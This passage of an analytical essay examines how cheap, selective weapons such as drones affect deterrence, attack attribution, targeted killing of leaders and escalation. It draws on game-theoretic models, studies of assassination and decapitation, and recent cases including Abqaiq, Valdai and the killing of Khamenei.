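One result is that one attacker's aggression makes the others more aggressive. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, who never attack together. Each attacks with probability 0.1, and the evidence points to the true attacker 80% of the time. The probability that B attacks and the evidence points to B is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that A attacks and the evidence wrongly points to B is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. When the evidence points to B, B is therefore guilty 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% of the time, and a victim who needs to be 70% sure will punish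 B.

Now A becomes more aggressive and attacks with probability 0.3. The probability that A attacks and the evidence wrongly points to B rises to 0.06, so the probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to it falls to 0.08 / 0.14, or about 57%. The victim no longer punishes B, although neither B's behavior nor the quality of the forensic work has changed.

| A attacks with probability | B attacks with probability | Chance A is guilty if evidence points to A | Chance B is guilty if evidence points to B | Does the victim punish B? |
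|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 92% | 57% | No |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 87% | 70% | Only just |

The chance that B is punished for an attack has dropped from 80% to zero. With V, K, H and R as before, B used to expect a punishment worth 32 for a gain of 8, and now expects the same gain with no punishment. B will therefore attack more often, until its own attacks make it a plausible culprit again. In this example, that happens when its probability of attacking reaches 0.175.

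The spiral stops there because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its attacks, each would look as guilty as before compared with the others. This lets Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, so it rules out sudden jumps between a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one.

A government therefore can't deter its enemies one by one. If it watches only the most aggressive, the others can attack and expect that enemy to be blamed. Some also imitate it. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, the attackers most worth imitating are the aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is so convincing. For drones, this would favour copying a well-known design that an obvious suspect already uses.

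### Better attribution can weaken deterrence

One might expect any improvement in detective work to help the victim. It usually does, but Baliga and colleagues find exceptions. Four changes always strengthen deterrence in their model:

- The defender raises fewer false alarms.
- It detects attacks that it used to miss, and never blames the wrong party for them.
- It detects more attacks of every kind, while its ability to identify the attacker stays the same.
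- It misses an attack altogether instead of noticing it and finding the evidence too muddled to punish the culprit.

An attack that the defender notices but can't trace adds to the confusion around other attacks, and so protects other attackers.

Chasing certainty can backfire. Baliga and colleagues show this with an example that has only one attacker, North Korea. 

The defender in this example has to be 50% sure before it punishes. A suspicious signal follows three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender punishes half of the attacks. Then the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. A suspicious signal without the snippet is now more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender responds to it with punishment less often.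 It punishes only about 42% of attacks, and North Korea attacks a third of the time. A government that learns to read flight data from wrecked drones might hesitate in the same way when a wreck contains none.

Detecting more attacks also backfires if the newly detected ones point to the wrong culprit. In another example, Iran punishes Israel or Saudi Arabia only if it is at least 75% sure that country attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but punishes either country when the evidence points to it. Then it starts to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. This makes evidence against Saudi Arabia too weak to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Its extra attacks also weaken the evidence against Israel, and in the end Iran punishes neither country and both attack whenever they can.

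In the model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a less destructive one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the mild option where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. This complicates the argument that cheap, limited strikes make threats more believable. Having the option of such strikes helps a government that would otherwise do nothing, but may weaken deterrence for one that would otherwise have retaliated harshly.

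Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender gains by committing in advance to punish more, but not after every signal. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga warns against promising overwhelming force at any sign of an attack, because others could exploit the promise by attacking and letting the defender blame someone else. He advises that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off."

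The model has two limitations when applied to drones. Cyberattacks can go unnoticed for years, whereas people notice explosions, so misidentification and false alarms matter more for drones than missed attacks do. More importantly, Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to punish the attacker if it knew who the attacker was. They assume this to isolate the effect of doubt, but real governments often know who attacked them and still do nothing. Three cases give some idea of how often doubt is the obstacle to punishment.

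### Khmeimim, January 2018

The night raid on Russia's bases in Syria, which involved 13 home-made drones, gave investigators unusually good material. Russia said it had shot down seven drones and brought down six by electronic means, three of which exploded on landing, according to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *A series of attacks against the Russian bases in Hmeymim and Tartus* (2018). The drones were made of wood, plywood and a great deal of duct tape. Russian officials then blamed a changing list of suspects:

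- On 8 January, the defence ministry suggested that a country with advanced satellite navigation had helped, which implied the United States. The Pentagon replied that Islamic State had used similar technology and that anyone could buy it.
- On 9 January, military sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the rebel group Ahrar al-Sham was probably responsible, and that data from the drones gave "partial proof".
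- On 10 January, the ministry said the drones had come from the village of Muazzara in Idlib province. Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry sends letters to chiefs of Turkish General Staff* reports that it wrote to Turkey, which was responsible for the ceasefire there.
- On 11 January, a Russian general hinted that the explosive might have come from Ukraine. President Putin cleared Turkey after talking to its president, and said of the culprits, "We know who they were", as Army Times' *Whose drones did the Russian military capture in Syria?* reports.
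- In October, a deputy defence minister accused the United States of coordinating the raid, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Orchestrated Drone Attack on Russian Base in Syria, Defense Ministry Says* (2018).

The evidence for the launch site was better than the evidence for a foreign sponsor. The general showed maps of flight routes that the ministry said it had downloaded from the captured drones, but DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's digital research group, points out that he offered no evidence for his other claims. All the parts were on sale online, and the investigative group Bellingcat, quoted by VOA, called the claim that the raid required a state's support "dubious". A source told the Wall Street Journal that the briefings were meant to distract from the base's vulnerability.

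Russia retaliated without waiting to be certain who was responsible. Within about a week of the drone attacks in Syria, it said it had found the group that launched them and killed its members with guided artillery, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says it Blew Up Terrorists Behind Syria Drone Attacks*. Outsiders could hardly check whether the dead were the right people. Russia was already bombing rebels in Idlib, so one more strike had few consequences for it, even if it hit the wrong group. Russia responded to the states it accused only with letters, hints and a speech.

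### Abqaiq, September 2019

The attack on Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September 2019 killed nobody but cut the world's oil supply by about 5%. The Houthis claimed it within hours. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Iran the same day and said there was no evidence that the attack had come from Yemen. Iran denied involvement.

The physical evidence soon supported Pompeo's account. Satellite images showed damage on the north-west sides of the tanks, whereas Yemen lies to the south. On 18 September Saudi officials displayed wreckage of drones and cruise missiles, said that the weapons were Iranian and had come from the north, and called Iran the sponsor. They did not identify the launch site. Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran five days later. In January 2020 a UN panel of experts rejected the Houthi claim, partly because the weapons probably lacked the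 range to reach the plants from Houthi territory.

In December 2019 the UN secretariat said it could not confirm that the weapons were Iranian, and it did not confirm this until June 2020. Nobody published proof of the exact launch site. But the case against Iran was probably strong enough within a week for a victim who needs to be 70% sure.

No military strike followed. President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded", but also told reporters that the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not the United States. His government imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent troops and air defences to the Gulf. American officials later told Reuters about a secret cyber operation against Iran. Saudi Arabia, whose remaining oil plants were within reach of the same weapons, said it preferred a political solution.

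The Abqaiq attack is the best support so far for the idea that a selective attack can have few political consequences for the attacker. It did enormous economic damage with 25 weapons, and leaders were under less pressure to respond because nobody died. Yet the attackers' identity was not much of a secret. The chance of punishment, q, was low mainly because a war with Iran looked worse to the victims than leaving the attack unanswered.

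### The claim about Putin's residence, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that 91 Ukrainian drones had flown at President Putin's residence near Valdai overnight, and that air defences had destroyed all of them. *Ukraine Launched Drone Attack on Putin's Valdai Residence, Lavrov Claims* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that he also said the same day that Russia had already chosen the targets and timing of its retaliation.

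The numbers did not match at first, because that morning the defence ministry had counted 41 drones over Novgorod, the region where the residence stands. In the evening it raised the total to 91 by adding 49 over Bryansk and one over Smolensk, which it said had been on their way there. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, notes in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025* (2025) that Bryansk's border is about 435 kilometres from Valdai and that the region has military targets of its own. The institute found none of the footage that usually follows Ukrainian strikes, and Russian opposition sources reported that local people had heard neither drones nor air defences. When asked about proof, Putin's spokesman said he did not think there should be any.

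Russia later offered evidence of the alleged drone attack on Putin's residence. On 1 January it said it had decoded a route file from a downed drone, and an admiral gave an American military attaché what he said was the part containing the file, The Jerusalem Post reports. By then, American intelligence had concluded that Ukraine had been trying to hit a military target in the same region, but not near the residence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *NSA and CIA find no evidence of drone attack on Putin's residence* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal.

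If that is right, there may have been a real attack, and everyone agreed on who was behind it but disputed what the drones were aimed at. This kind of doubt matters more for selective weapons than for others, because the choice of target determines how serious the attack is, and when a drone is shot down on the way, there is no strike to show what its target was. A route file could settle the question, but only for people who trust whoever extracted it.

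On the night of 8 January Russia attacked Ukraine with hundreds of drones, dozens of missiles and an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile it had used only once before. At least four people died in Kyiv, and about half of the city's apartment buildings lost their heating, according to Michigan Public's *Russia uses its new Oreshnik missile in a big attack on Ukraine* (2026). Russia called the attack retaliation for Valdai. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Claims Oreshnik Missile Struck Aircraft Repair Plant in Lviv Region* (2026) reports that Russia later said the Oreshnik had hit an aircraft repair plant there. Moscow was still making its accusation in August 2026, when a deputy foreign minister said there was no doubt that Ukraine's Western backers had been involved, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026).

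### Doubt or reluctance?

In these cases the strength of the evidence predicts the response poorly. The best evidence, against Iran, led to sanctions. Russia shelled a rebel group within a week on partial evidence, and it launched a large missile attack within eleven days over a claim that American intelligence rejected. The consequences of retaliating explain the pattern much better. Russia was already at war with both parties it struck, and neither could do much worse to it in return, while the United States and Saudi Arabia would have had to start a war.

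Attackers therefore escaped punishment more because governments were reluctant to retaliate than because they doubted who was responsible, at least where the attacker was a state that could hit back. Doubt was still useful to governments that did not want to act. Saudi Arabia's silence about the launch site may have reflected a gap in its knowledge, but it also spared the kingdom from saying that Iran had attacked it from Iranian soil. A leader who calls for more investigation can let a crisis cool without admitting that the attacker has got away with it.

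Three well-known cases can't settle the matter, because unsolved attacks tend to be less famous, and attacks that never happened because the attacker feared discovery leave no record. Doubt about who is responsible sometimes prevents a response. In September 2025 drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours, and Danish officials said a capable operator was behind them but could not say who. Those drones did no physical damage, and Denmark would hardly have gone to war over them even if it had known who sent them.

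The cases suggest that anonymity matters less to escalation than *Slaughterbots* implies. A strong state attacked by a weak group may retaliate on thin evidence, because it risks little by striking the most likely suspect. A strong state that carries out an attack may escape punishment even when the evidence is good. Anonymity should matter most between these extremes, where the victim is willing to retaliate but would suffer badly if it hit the wrong country.

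### What false accusations add

A false accusation can weaken deterrence even if nobody believes it. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a potential attacker compares its chance of being punished if it attacks with its chance if it holds back. Suppose a country faces an 80% chance of punishment if it attacks and, because its enemy invents pretexts, a 70% chance if it doesn't. Only the extra 10 percentage points can deter it. If R, the harm from punishment, is 40, attacking adds an expected loss of 4, which is less than the 8 the country stands to gain, so it attacks. Russia was bombarding Ukraine heavily before the Valdai claim, and the threat of further retaliation can't have given Ukraine much reason for restraint.

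Cheap drones also make false accusations easier. A false claim of a nuclear explosion would be exposed, because seismic stations and satellites in many countries would have recorded a real one. But an army that reports shooting down drones every night can easily add invented ones, and most of the physical evidence is on its own territory. The claim can also be hard to disprove, since the drones were supposedly shot down before they reached their target.

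The accuser may gain from a few days of uncertainty. Putin phoned Trump about the alleged attack a day after Trump had met Ukraine's president and left optimistic about peace. Trump said he was "very angry", according to Liptak and Cohen in *CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack*. Two days later the CIA's director briefed him, and he shared an editorial that dismissed the Russian story. The United States had its own intelligence and was in no hurry to act. A government without such intelligence, or one that expected another attack within hours, might have acted on the first call.

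Russia would probably have bombed Kyiv that January even without the story about Valdai. The Institute for the Study of War thought the Kremlin might use the story mainly to justify rejecting peace proposals, and Putin's spokesman did announce a harder negotiating position. But the accusation also let Russia present the Oreshnik strike as a justified reply. The missile came down in a region that borders Poland, a NATO member. Britain, France and Germany called the attack "escalatory and unacceptable", and Ukraine requested an urgent UN Security Council meeting.

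## Targeted killing of leaders and officials

The death of a single president, general or scientist may be very valuable to an enemy, so V in the attack inequality can be large even when the attack is tiny. With an indiscriminate weapon, the consequences for the attacker of all the other deaths outweigh that value. Nobody would use a nuclear weapon to kill one person, for example, because it would destroy the surrounding city and the attacker would be held responsible. A selective weapon avoids most of these consequences.

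Poisons are a partial exception, because a killer can use a minute dose. Kallenborn cites Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident assassinated in London with a ricin pellet in 1978, and Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, killed with the nerve agent VX in 2017. Both substances are usually classed as weapons of mass destruction, but here they were used selectively. However, the killers had to get close enough to touch their victims.

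### What protects leaders

Most assassins need to get close. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) covers attempts on the lives of national leaders since 1875. Attackers used guns in 55% of them, and only 4% took place outside the leader's own country. Someone who shoots a president at close range will probably die or go to prison. Attackers have increasingly used explosives, although these kill the leader far less often, and Jones and Olken suspect they choose them because an assassin can set off a bomb from a safe distance. A drone increases that distance, so cheap drones weaken restricted access to the leader more than any other protection. Autonomy weakens it further if the guards rely on jamming.

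The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's top nuclear scientist, in November 2020 shows that a capable state may need little physical access to its target. Articles of War's *State Practice in Assassination* (2024) reports that the weapon was allegedly an AI-assisted machine gun controlled remotely by satellite. A person still chose the target, so the weapon was not autonomous. The killers also needed to know where he would be, and a better gun would not have given them that information.

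Even rich states have failed to kill leaders because they could not locate them. In 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi, who survived because American and Israeli intelligence could not pinpoint him, according to Just Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026). In 2003 the United States bombed a farm where it wrongly thought Saddam Hussein was staying. The strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 succeeded because the CIA had learned of a meeting of Iranian leaders.

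A weapon that recognises faces could make up for some missing intelligence. Kallenborn notes that a drone able to stay in the air for a long time could wait for its victim to appear. That helps an attacker who knows the right building but not the right time, but it hardly helps one who knows only the city, because searching a crowd for one face produces many false alarms. Cheap drones therefore give small states and armed groups a way to strike, but not the CIA's knowledge of whom to strike and when. They can do without that knowledge when targeting leaders who give speeches, attend parades or live at a known address, which includes most elected politicians.

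Fear of reprisal also protects leaders. After Czechoslovak agents trained in Britain killed the SS general Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, German forces destroyed the village of Lidice and murdered its men. If attackers could stay anonymous, they would fear reprisal less, but governments at war don't need much proof before they retaliate.

### The norm against killing foreign leaders

Killing foreign leaders has also carried a stigma. In 1939, a year before Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities, the British military attaché in Berlin offered to have Hitler shot. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, replied that Britain had not reached the stage of using "assassination as a substitute for diplomacy".

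In *Norms and Security*, the political scientist Ward Thomas (2000) argues that great powers prohibited assassination, while accepting wars that kill thousands, because the ban reinforced their position. It made large-scale war, at which they excel, look legitimate, and it ruled out a method that a weak state or a small group could use against them. Thomas thought the norm might be declining because terrorism and guerrilla war had made violence less conventional.

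On this account, cheap drones should make strong states value the norm against assassination more, since they have the most to lose from a weapon that anyone can buy. President Kennedy said of assassination plots that "we would all be targets". But the United States and Israel, which have some of the world's best weapons and intelligence for targeted killing, have done the most to weaken the norm.

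American presidents have banned assassination by executive order since 1976, but Just Security shows how their lawyers interpreted the ban more and more narrowly. In 1986 the Reagan administration said it had aimed at Qaddafi's command centre, and it had prepared a statement calling his death a stroke of luck in case he was killed. In 1991 American aircraft attacked every place where Saddam Hussein might have been, while officials insisted that they did not carry out assassinations. These denials were unconvincing, but they showed that officials still found the act embarrassing. By contrast, President Trump celebrated Khamenei's death on social media.

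Vincent Keating expected the norm against assassination to keep protecting heads of state. His *Membership has its Privileges* (2022) suggested that fears of targeted killing spreading to relations among all states might be exaggerated, because the American strikes that states had tolerated were against suspected terrorists, who were outside the society of states. In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta argue that Khamenei's killing breached this protection. The attackers openly claimed the killing and called him evil instead of offering a credible legal case. Duroy and Trenta argue that each muted reaction reduces the consequences of the next killing for the attackers, and that drones make such killings easier to copy.

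Scholars dispute whether the law ever contained such a norm. Margot Donzé points out in Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026) that treaties give leaders special protection only while they are abroad. At home they depend on the general ban on attacking other states. Duroy and Trenta replied that by "norm" they meant a shared expectation whose breach brings stigma, not a specific rule. Stigma matters most to an attacker weighing H and R, and Khamenei's killing brought little of it. Al Majalla's *Assassinations and international relations after the US-Iran War* (2026) found that surprisingly few governments condemned the killing.

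Other governments seem to have noticed that states face few consequences for targeted killings. Canada suspects Indian agents of involvement in the killing of a Sikh activist near Vancouver in 2023. India denies this. A former American intelligence official, quoted by Articles of War, imagined India's prime minister reasoning that the Americans, Israelis, Saudis and Russians all do it with little consequence.

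### How often attempts succeed, and what follows

The effect of killing a leader is hard to measure because assassins tend to strike in countries that are already in crisis, where the changes that follow might have happened anyway. Jones and Olken addressed this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck, so later differences between countries where the leader died and those where the leader survived probably come from the death itself. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin and killed bystanders.

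"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" uses the archives of three American newspapers to identify attempts on the most powerful politician in each country between 1875 and 2004, excluding coups and plots discovered in advance. Of 298 attempts, 251 went as far as the use of a weapon, and about one in four of those (59) killed the leader, a rate that has not changed much over time. Attackers with guns killed the leader in about 30% of cases and those with explosives in 7%, though explosives hurt far more bystanders.

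The death of an autocrat made a transition to democracy 13 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Killing democratic leaders did not change their countries' institutions. The findings on war were mixed:

- In small conflicts, a leader's death raised the chance of an escalation by 33 points.
- In large wars, it lowered the chance that the fighting continued by 25 points, but this evidence was weak and disappeared for the period after 1945.
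- In countries at peace, it made no difference to the start of new wars whether the leader lived or died.

The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Jones and Olken found more conflict in years with an assassination attempt, whether it failed or succeeded, than in similar years without one. An attempt may provoke a war even if it fails, or people may try to kill leaders when a war is already coming. The statistics can't rule out the second explanation.

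An assassination attempt therefore has a small average effect on the chance of democracy. If success makes democracy 13 percentage points more likely and failure makes it one point less likely, an attempt that works a quarter of the time adds about 2.5 points on average. A more reliable weapon that worked 80% of the time would add about 10 points, if the estimates still applied.

Reliability also changes the attack inequality, because V is the value of the victim's death multiplied by the chance of causing it. The table shows the highest chance of punishment at which an attempt is still worthwhile if the death is worth 40, in the same invented units as before, and K and H are both 1.

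| Chance of killing the victim | V | Highest acceptable chance of punishment if R is 40 | If R is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as with explosives | 2.8 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 25%, as in all serious attempts | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 80%, a hypothetical accurate weapon | 32 | 75% | 7.5% |

Making the weapon free would raise the limit in the second row only from 20% to 22.5%. Accuracy matters much more than price. But if the victim's country would go to war over the death, as the last column assumes, even a very accurate weapon is worth using only when the attacker expects to escape blame or retaliation.

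These data cover a century of attacks, mostly by domestic killers with guns and bombs, and end in 2004. A country may react quite differently when a foreign air strike kills its dictator than when one of its own citizens does.

### Whether armed groups survive the loss of a leader

Governments have used targeted killing mostly against terrorists and insurgents, and two studies published together in 2012 concluded that it works. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. Groups that lost their top leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than those that did not. Price expected terrorist groups to find leaders hard to replace because the groups are violent, secretive, and held together more by ideas than by money.

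In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) studied campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003 and, like Jones and Olken, compared successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. In a year when a government captured or killed the insurgents' leader, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Johnston found little sign that failed attempts backfired.

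Jenna Jordan, a political scientist who has studied more than a thousand such cases, reviewed both papers and was not persuaded. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects that Price treats all terrorist groups as if they depended on charismatic leaders, though some run like bureaucracies, such as al-Qaeda in Iraq, which kept detailed records despite the risk. About 30% of the groups in Price's study ended within two years of losing their leader, and if the rest took a decade, something else may have ended them. Jordan also notes that Johnston's data stop in 2003, before the United States began killing leaders in large numbers, often without destroying their groups.

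The two camps agree that a group's age matters. Price found that killing a leader has less effect on older groups, and according to Fair Observer, the effect falls by half in the first ten years and may disappear after about twenty. Jordan had already found a similar threshold. Jordan's later book, *Leadership Decapitation*, explains success and failure by a group's infrastructure, ideology and popular support. A young band of fighters may collapse without its founder, while a movement that collects taxes and runs schools will probably appoint a successor.

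Price also found that capturing a leader worked about as well as killing one, and a prisoner can be questioned. A drone is therefore less useful to a government whose police or soldiers can reach the leader.

A killing that harms only its target can still provoke heavy retaliation. In 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, with a booby-trapped phone that harmed nobody else. Jordan cites the four bus bombings that followed, which killed more than fifty people. Hamas was avenging Ayyash himself, so sparing bystanders did not prevent the retaliation.

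### Cheap drones and expensive weapons

Attacks on leaders since 2018 show a sharp difference between cheap drones and the weapons of rich states.

| Year | Target | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela | Small drones | Unhurt |
| 2019 | Officers at a military parade in Yemen | Houthi drone | Head of military intelligence died |
| 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, prime minister of Iraq | Small drones | Survived |
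| 2024 | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, Sudan's military ruler | Drones | Unhurt |
| 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | One-way drone | Not at home |
| 2020 | Qassem Soleimani, Iranian general | Large remotely piloted drone | Killed |
| 2024 | Hassan Nasrallah, leader of Hezbollah | Aircraft | Killed |
| 2025 | Iranian commanders and scientists | Mostly aircraft | Many killed |
| 2025 | Ahmed al-Rahawi, Houthi prime minister | Aircraft | Killed |
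| 2025 | Hamas leaders in Qatar | Aircraft | Leaders survived, six others died |
| 2026 | Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of Iran | Aircraft | Killed |

Cheap drones killed a senior figure in one of these five attacks, which is close to the historical rate for all weapons. The list is not a fair sample, since it omits unreported attacks, and the states with the best aircraft also have the best spies. Nothing suggests that any of the cheap drones recognised its target. Three of the attacks hit military ceremonies and two hit homes, where the attackers could expect to find the leader without special intelligence.

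The attacks had few consequences abroad. Maduro blamed Colombia's president and the opposition for the explosions over his parade in Caracas, and his police arrested an opposition member of parliament. This fits Jones and Olken's finding that autocrats may tighten control after a failed attempt. Nobody claimed the attack on al-Kadhimi's house in Baghdad, which came four weeks after parties linked to Iran-backed militias had lost seats in an election. Al-Kadhimi said he knew who had done it and called for calm, since a fight with the militias could have torn the country apart.

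Kallenborn thought in 2020 that states would seldom choose drone swarms for assassination because swarms are easy to spot, there are many defences against them, and any downed drone reveals who sent it. He expected the exceptions to be attackers who don't mind being identified, such as a government at war or a terrorist group that wants publicity. One or two drones are harder to spot, and all the attackers in the first five rows used small numbers.

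Criminal and rebel groups have drones, but so far have mostly used them as artillery. Mexican cartels drop explosives on rivals, soldiers and villages. In December 2025 Colombian guerrillas killed seven soldiers in a base attack that involved drones. But teenage gunmen killed the mayor of Uruapan, in a Mexican state where cartels use drones heavily, and the Colombian presidential candidate Miguel Uribe Turbay. An organisation that can recruit a teenager to shoot someone at a rally, and doesn't much care whether he escapes, already has a cheap and selective way to kill.

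Haiti's government has used small explosive drones against gang leaders. In September 2025, one attack during a gang leader's birthday party in Port-au-Prince killed at least eight children, but the leader survived. The weapon was cheap, but its selectivity depended on the people who chose where and when to use it.

### Killing Iran's leadership

Israel's surprise attack on Iran in June 2025 killed the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the chief of the armed forces and, by an Israeli ambassador's count, at least 14 nuclear scientists. Aircraft did most of the killing. Israeli agents had also smuggled small, cheap drones into Iran, but used them mainly against air defences and missile launchers, helping the aircraft get through.

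On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States went much further, killing Khamenei within an hour of the start of the war. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) lists eleven senior figures killed by June, six of them on the first day. They included the men who had replaced the two commanders killed in 2025. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser whom early reports had wrongly declared dead in 2025, was also killed.

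Michigan Public (2026) describes the opening strike as a highly sophisticated operation that relied on advanced intelligence and equipment, so it is weak evidence for a claim about cheap weapons. It is better evidence that selectivity can be acceptable without being perfect. The strike on Khamenei also killed his daughter, his daughter-in-law and at least one grandchild, and the one on Ali Larijani, the security chief, killed members of his family. Those deaths did the attackers very little political harm.

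The killings did not topple the regime. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and other officials filled the empty posts. In *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), Majid Yeganeh uses the work of the political scientist Robert Pape to explain why. Modern war is too complex for anyone to direct from the top, so even dictators let commanders act on their own. A successor may also be less willing to compromise, because a foreign attack makes concessions look like surrender. There was also no organised opposition ready to take over.

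Venezuela is the best recent case on the other side. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro, and his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, has put up only token resistance to American demands. The operation used soldiers to capture Maduro, which no drone could have done, and left in place a government that was willing to deal.

None of this has persuaded Washington that the killings were worthless. In July, Trump said he might kill a third "level" of Iranian leaders (Nerozzi, 2026, *Trump contemplates assassinating more Iranian leaders, warns he 'may be gone too'*). In November, American officers proposed targeting senior Iranians again to remove hardliners and force a deal, according to NBC reporting cited in *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime* (DePetris, 2026). An attack is tempting when the person ordering it thinks V is high, and leaders may overrate the importance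 of other leaders.

### Whether leaders become cautious or strike first

A leader who starts a war usually risks other people's lives, and might be more careful if the enemy could reach them personally. Jones and Olken found some support for this, since small conflicts tended to calm down after failed assassination attempts, perhaps because the attempts had frightened the leaders. Jones and Olken stress that this part of their analysis is speculative.

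The threat of being killed deters only leaders who believe that restraint will make them safer. Suppose a leader expects a 5% chance of being killed this year in peacetime and 30% after starting a war. That is a strong reason for peace. But if spies report that the enemy plans to kill the leader anyway, so that the chance is 30% without a war and 20% after striking first, war becomes the safer choice. Similarly, in the attribution model, a threat of punishment stops working if the punishment will come regardless.

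Something like this may have happened in July 2026. *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Israeli officials gave Trump's team intelligence about new Iranian plots to kill him shortly before he declared the ceasefire with Iran over. There had also been exchanges of fire that week, so it is unclear how much the warning mattered. Israel had helped kill Khamenei and had its own reasons to keep up the pressure on Iran.

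Since Soleimani's killing in 2020, Iranian officials have authorised attempts on Trump, his secretary of state and his national security adviser, and pursued the last two even after they had left office. R usually falls on a country, but here it falls on the individuals who ordered the killing, and it can last for the rest of their lives. None of these plots has succeeded. If cheap drones give weaker states a better chance of success, they will make killing foreign leaders easier but also more dangerous for those who order it. Leaders of open societies may have the most to fear, because they have to appear in public.

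Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has responded to the danger by staying out of sight, and by July he had not appeared in public since before the war. Naharnet's *Iran supreme leader vows revenge for father's killing* (2026) quotes a written message in which he promised vengeance and added that it did not depend on his "personal existence". The message was partly mourning, but it was also a sensible reply to a threat of assassination, because killing him gains the attacker less if revenge will come whoever is in charge. North Korea has reportedly gone further and ordered an automatic nuclear response if Kim Jong Un is assassinated.

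Leaders who hide by avoiding phones and meetings learn less about what is happening, and they can't easily stop a subordinate or negotiate a truce.

Small drones may make leaders less eager to strike first and more suspicious of people in their own country. A government that fears bombers can try to destroy them on their runways, but it can't bomb drones hidden in garages in its own capital, so it has to look for the people who might launch them. Iranian police said they detained about 21,000 suspects during the twelve-day war in June 2025.

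## How a selective strike can lead to a wider war

An attacker has to guess what punishment will follow, and sometimes it is a war that neither side planned. R, the attacker's loss from punishment in the attack inequality, is therefore an average over very different outcomes. Suppose the victim usually answers with a strike that causes the attacker a loss of 12, but one time in a hundred the fighting grows into a war that causes a loss of 4,000. The average loss is about 52. If V is 10, and K and H are 1 each, an attacker who overlooks the risk of war thinks the attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment is below 67%. Including that risk lowers the limit to about 15%.

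Cheap selective weapons could cause either of the two kinds of unplanned escalation that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish in *A Stable Nuclear Future*. Escalation is accidental if a state does something it never meant to do, for example because a weapon malfunctions. It is inadvertent if the state meant to act but did not know that the act crossed one of the other side's red lines.

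### Casualties that rise in small steps

Russell argues that conflicts fought with autonomous weapons can grow from ten casualties to a hundred thousand with "no identifiable calamitous threshold". Russell credits the point to others, and thinks it separates these weapons from nuclear ones more than the lack of fallout does. Suppose, for example, that an attack kills ten people and each later attack kills 20% more than the one before. The 27th attack would kill more than 1,000 people and the 52nd more than 100,000, though no attack would be much worse than the last.

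The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity" (quoted in Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). Breaking the nuclear taboo would be new activity. Schelling used poison gas to explain why such thresholds hold. Enemies who cannot talk to each other can both recognise a rule of no gas, but a rule allowing some gas would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. Drones are already widely used, so no equally simple line is left to draw.

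The process starts with an attack that the victim thinks is not worth a war. When the victim doesn't retaliate, the attacker believes the next attack will be safe too. Each attack is only slightly worse than the last, so the victim believes it would be blamed for starting a war if it retaliated. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Allied aircraft shot some of them down, Poland called for consultations, and NATO sent more air defences, but NATO did not attack Russia. Twenty crewed Russian bombers over Poland would surely have led to something more serious.

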